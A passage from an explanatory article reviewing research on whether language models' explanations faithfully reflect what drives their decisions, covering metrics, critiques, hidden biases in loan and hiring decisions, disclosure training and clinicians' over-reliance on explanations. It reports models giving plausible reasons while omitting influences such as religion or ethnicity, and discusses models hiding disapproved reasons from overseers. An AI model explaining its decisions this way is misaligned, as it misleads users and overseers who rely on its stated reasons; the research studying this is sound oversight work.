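(8 × 81 − 2 × 9) / √(10 × 90 × 17 × 83) = 0.56.

The first product multiplies the two kinds of correct result, 8 influential words mentioned and 81 others left out. The second multiplies the two kinds of error. Under the root are the numbers of influential, other, mentioned and unmentioned words. If half the insertions were influential and the model mentioned words at the same rates, the score would be higher:

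| | 10 influential, 90 others | 50 influential, 50 others |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 8 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Other words mentioned | 9 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| phi-CCT | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| F-AUROC, from this one point | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Influential insertions can be very rare. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the prediction of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When influential insertions are this rare, mentioning insertions that had no influence lowers the correlation more than omitting ones that did, which favours short explanations. Qwen looked more faithful by both correlations when the researchers asked it to be concise.

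F-AUROC avoids this by using only the two rates, which don't depend on the mix. The researchers ask a model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points, including the corners for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. With a single point, where the explanations mention 80% of influential words and 10% of other words, the area is (1 + 0.80 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.85. A model whose mentions are unrelated to influence gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

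### Larger models and instruction-tuning

The study of 75 models, first published in 2025 and since revised, covers 13 model families. Its open models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers made 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets. Larger models were more faithful within each family, and every measure rose with accuracy on the task.

Of the 75 models, 34 had only been trained to continue text, and 41 had also gone through instruction-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Tuning made it possible to control the length of explanations, but it did not clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning what mattered and leaving out what didn't. The tuned models seemed more faithful on ECQA and the untuned ones on e-SNLI, but this may only reflect the length of their explanations.

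Siegel and colleagues caution that the trend with model size may not hold for decisions that people would disapprove of. Their tasks test common sense, and there may be only one natural way to solve them. A capable model trained to give plausible reasons could therefore describe its own decision correctly by coincidence.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) measured faithfulness differently. It asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit a text just enough to change their own prediction, then checked whether the prediction changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This agrees with the 75-model study, but success may depend more on editing skill than on self-knowledge. If a model turns a glowing film review into a hostile one, almost any classifier's prediction will change,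 including the model's own.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. Noah Siegel, who led the 75-model study, is a co-author. The researchers gave 18 models cases from real datasets, such as patients with possible heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in at most two features, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. The score is the gain in the predictors' accuracy from seeing the explanation, as a share of the largest possible gain. A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, is 6 of a possible 20 points, so the score is 30%.

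Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Qwen 3 models scored higher with each increase in size, and Gemma 3 models trended upward, but proprietary models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering much once a model is moderately capable. In the 75-model study, however, larger proprietary models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones in the same family. The difference may lie in the tests, since mentioning an inserted adjective is easier than conveying how several medical facts combine.

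Even capable models gave some badly misleading explanations. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests such as the CT do not measure faithfulness. These tests compare a model's outputs with one another without examining its internal processes, and an answer and explanation could agree even if different processes produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank say the tests measure self-consistency, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. When they compared several tests on 11 models, the results differed widely, and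 they could neither detect nor rule out a relation with model size.

Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If inserting a word shifts the probabilities, the decision depends on that word in that context, and one can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that examining a model's internal activity also isn't guaranteed to reveal its reasoning, since an earlier method for detecting a model's knowledge this way often picked up unrelated features.

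The reply is convincing about omissions but less so about mentions, because a mention doesn't show that the word played the role the explanation gives it. The CCT and its successors only check whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a variant with the same stem, so they would count "this detail is irrelevant" as a mention and miss a synonym. They can also miss a real reason if the text already contains another sufficient one, because adding the second barely changes the probabilities.

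Parcalabescu and Frank propose an alternative, CC-SHAP, which compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. It measures these contributions with Shapley values, so the ambiguity that Camburu and her co-authors found in those values also affects CC-SHAP. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP too measures self-consistency.

Another objection is that tests based on changing the input don't suit language models. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that trivial changes such as a missing comma can alter its answer. The model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training.

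The first problem is partly solved, because Siegel and colleagues always take the model's most probable next word, which avoids random variation. The last problem is more serious for tests that delete words than for tests that insert them, because an inserted word that the model ignores just counts as having no influence. Sensitivity to trivial changes is harder to solve. The answer may change because the insertion disturbed the sentence rather than because of what the word meant, and the CCT doesn't separate these two causes. Mayne and colleagues also criticise random insertions for producing irrelevant or incoherent texts. The 75-model study kept only the 5% of insertions that a language model judged most natural, which should reduce this problem.

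Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that models have any access to the processes behind their answers, but Mayne and colleagues have evidence to the contrary. A model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

One way to settle such disputes is to check the tests on models whose reasons are known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by giving models false facts. If one version of a model is given the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is, both will answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons. A good test should give the first version a higher score for the explanation about Berlin than for the one about London.

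None of the seven tests did significantly better than chance on all four tasks with both models. The CT scored 0.000 throughout because its only possible results are "faithful" and "unfaithful", and the benchmark counts ties as failures. Other tests scored much higher when the researchers replaced such binary results with a continuous measure. The researchers present this as support for the reasoning behind the CCT.

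The support is weak because random numbers would also break the ties and score about 0.5. On the fact-checking task, one continuous test scored 0.824 with Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.280 with Gemma 2. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the continuous tests stayed near 0.5. The models also didn't always adopt the false facts, especially in the analogy task. The CCT itself can't be evaluated on this benchmark in its current form, because it scores many explanations together and the benchmark compares two explanations of a single answer.

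## Explanations as a means of oversight, and their effect on people

Camburu and her co-authors measure faithfulness partly for safety reasons. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel and colleagues argue that if explanations are faithful, people could oversee an AI system by scanning its explanations for anything they disapprove of, such as racial or gender bias, deception, or power-seeking. The idea comes from Tamera Lanham, who proposed in 2022 that language models should think out loud so that people could check their reasoning.

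For explanations to work as oversight, the model has to put its reasons into words, and those words have to be faithful, meaning they reflect what drove the decision. A reader also has to recognise a bad reason and act on it. Siegel and colleagues focus on faithfulness. Camburu said in 2023 that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, but that some degree of it is necessary.

A model's average score may not show whether it is faithful enough for oversight. The commonsense tasks in the 75-model study by Siegel and colleagues gave models no reason to hide how they decided. Overseers care most about decisions whose real reasons people would reject. If a model hides those reasons in particular, its scores on ordinary tasks will overstate its faithfulness. The researchers also warn that developers might treat good scores as enough evidence of safety and use a model too early in high-stakes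 situations. They suggest testing models on tasks where getting the best score requires using information the instructions forbid.

### Influences that models leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether models' chains of thought reveal what sways their decisions about people. Camburu initiated the project. The researchers looked for unverbalized biases, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites in its chain of thought. These biases need not be unfair.

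Earlier audits usually began with a list of suspects, such as gender and race. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes factors that might affect the decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A third model discards factors whose versions differ in other ways too, which removed 42% of the candidates.
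3. The tested model decides on both versions. If the factor has no effect, the decision should change equally often in each direction, so the researchers test for an imbalance. They set a stricter threshold when they test more factors.
4. A further model checks whether the chains of thought cite the factor as a reason. If the tested model cites it in more than 30% of its ordinary answers, or of the pairs where its decision changed, the researchers drop the factor, because the model has disclosed it.

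They applied this to seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students to university. The search found 52 unverbalized biases, which shifted acceptance rates by 3.4 percentage points on average. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The search also found factors that earlier audits had not covered. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

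In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in one sentence, about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither chain of thought cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

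Ethnicity had a larger effect on Claude's loan decisions, at 6.0 points, but Claude cited it in only 1.7% of the decisions that changed. One applicant was a janitor who stated an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude rejected it, calling the income implausible for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. The rejection would seem sensible to an overseer who read it alone.

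A difference within any single pair could be a coincidence, because the models answered with some randomness and gave only one answer per version. The published figures for religion imply that about 14% of the decisions changed, roughly 9% in favour of the minority religion and 5% against it. Chance should produce equal numbers in each direction, so religion must account for at least the difference, which is about a quarter of the changes. Claude cited religion in only an eighth of the changed decisions. Even if religion mattered in all of those, Claude left it out of about half the decisions that religion changed.

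About a third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. These intervals probably overstate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the two versions of an application were unrelated, while the main test compares them in pairs.

To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to be biased for or against 20 factors, either openly or while keeping the bias out of its chain of thought. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the checking model mistook related financial terms for a disclosure of the bias. This is good evidence that the method works, though only for one model and for biases that came from an instruction.

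Its findings are harder to interpret. A rewritten application may differ in more than the intended factor. For example, a woman's name may make a career history look unusual, and the model may be responding to that instead. The hiring task used only one job description, for software engineering, so the preference for women might not hold for nursing. Some of the unmentioned factors may be legitimate grounds for a decision. The search also can't find a factor that the first model doesn't propose.

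A model can also pass this test without being unbiased or candid. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in university admissions, largely because it mentions demographic factors so often. The method counts a factor as mentioned even if the model dismisses it, as Grok did when it called an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that statement would mislead an overseer more than saying nothing would.

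### Training models to disclose influences

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, including Camburu, tried to train this kind of omission out of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They either inserted a random word into a question or added an opinion after it, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The opinions always favoured a wrong answer.

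In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might change its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several explanations and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would average only 0.5.

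In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen3-8B learned to do this fairly well. The correlation between its replies and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words, and from about zero to 0.592 for opinions. But when asked to explain their answers, the models trained this way often failed to disclose the influence, and instead gave generic explanations or denied that the word had mattered.

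Reinforcement learning improved disclosure. The table gives scores on the phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. The last column is for two datasets that the researchers did not use in training.

| Insertion | Model | Before training | After training | After, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Random words | Qwen3-8B | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
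| Opinions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Opinions | Qwen3-8B | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

These scores come from the paper's appendix, which differs from the main text in places. The main text gives 0.664 and 0.607 as the scores for detecting opinions too, but the appendix gives 0.592 for Qwen. The appendix's detection scores for Llama appear to be in the wrong rows.

Training on one kind of insertion barely helped with the other. The main text reports that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and the authors take this as a hint that it learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But the appendix lists that score for the reverse case, training on opinions and testing on random words. It lists a score of only 0.057 on opinions after training on random words, up from 0.038 before training. Qwen showed almost no transfer in either direction.

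A shortcut could explain the high scores for opinions. Since every opinion favoured a wrong answer, a model that gives the same answer has probably followed the opinion. It could learn to mention the opinion whenever its answer matches, without any insight into its own reasoning. That rule would work on new datasets, as Qwen's training did, but not for random words. Overseers would still benefit from the disclosure, but the rule wouldn't reveal influences that don't recommend an answer, such as religion in the loan applications.

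The gains may also be inflated because the researchers determined which insertions mattered only once, before training, and didn't update these labels as the model changed. The model's decisions may have shifted towards the old labels, which would raise its score without making its explanations more faithful. The researchers did not measure this shift or check whether the models became less accurate at the tasks.

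In the 75-model study, Siegel and colleagues raised a further risk of training on a faithfulness score. If developers also reward explanations that people like, a model could learn to be faithful except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

Cheah and colleagues see such training as one part of oversight, alongside faithfulness tests and methods that examine a model's internals. Barez and colleagues are also wary of relying on explanations alone, and argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how well today's oversight would withstand advances in AI and what could weaken it.

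### Explanations for chest X-rays

In a seminar abstract for the University of Edinburgh, Camburu warns that a model "lying" to its users may dangerously influence how they see the model, and therefore what they decide. In her ICML tutorial slides, she adds that unfaithful explanations can make people trust a system too little or too much. She and her colleagues studied such effects in medicine, for which they needed a model that could explain its readings of X-rays.

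In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for this purpose, MIMIC-NLE. Radiologists often explain their findings in their reports, so the researchers extracted explanations from a public collection of 227,827 reports instead of asking radiologists to write new ones. They searched for phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for" and used a labelling program to identify which of 14 findings each sentence mentioned.

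The researchers then had to work out which finding was the diagnosis and which was the evidence. If a sentence mentions pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the consolidation is usually evidence for the pneumonia. If it mentions consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the consolidation may be evidence for the atelectasis, or something else may explain both. With a radiologist's help, the researchers mapped which findings could be evidence for which diagnoses, then wrote 12 rules for the clear combinations. The rules produced 38,003 explanations. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and judged 92 correct.

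The explanations are repetitive. *WeNLEX* (2026), a later paper on the same task, reports that about 77% cite lung opacity, a general term for an unusually white area of lung on a scan, and about 15% have no evidence label. This makes automatic scoring unreliable. Of the three models that Kayser and colleagues trained, TieNet matched the radiologists' evidence most often, in 78% of cases, probably by referring to lung opacity in general terms. Yet a clinician gave its explanations the lowest average rating, 2.60 out of 5. The best-rated model got 2.90, and the radiologists' own explanations got only 3.20, partly because the clinician sometimes disagreed with them or lacked the patient's history.

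### A study with clinicians

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues used a model trained on MIMIC-NLE to test how explanations affect medical decisions. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

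Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a text explanation, a saliency map, or both. A saliency map highlights the regions of the image that most affected the prediction. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the predictions. Three radiologists had checked the AI's advice and rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

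Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were less accurate with text alone than with a map alone (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong advice. Text was especially misleading when the AI was wrong but its explanation was fairly accurate about the X-ray. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

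Text also made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was right but its explanation was poor, which raised accuracy in those cases by 6.6 points over maps and 5.7 points over the combination. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text seems to have made people more likely to agree with the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad.

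This is a problem for oversight, which relies on readers recognising a bad decision by the bad reasons given for it. Poor explanations did help participants notice that the AI was wrong, but the effect was weaker for text than for maps. Combining text and maps worked best when good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, 4.5 points more than with maps alone and 7.1 points more than with text alone.

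The participants' preferences did not match what helped them. On average, they ranked text first and maps last, lower than having no explanation. They thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate. Camburu had argued in her thesis that sentences are easier to understand than feature scores. These clinicians did prefer sentences, but that preference may be part of why they trusted the sentences too much.

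The differences for wrong advice are significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests, so their exact size is uncertain. The study was also a single online session, and doctors might become more careful after longer use. It measured the explanations' factual correctness but not their faithfulness, so it can't show whether more faithful explanations would have reduced over-reliance.

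Later research on skin disease suggests that expertise offers some protection. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia found that the benefits and risks of explanations depended on the user's expertise. Digital Health Insights describes a dermatology study in which a language model's explanations, even intentionally poor ones, often made people more confident in wrong answers, though trained clinicians were much harder to persuade.
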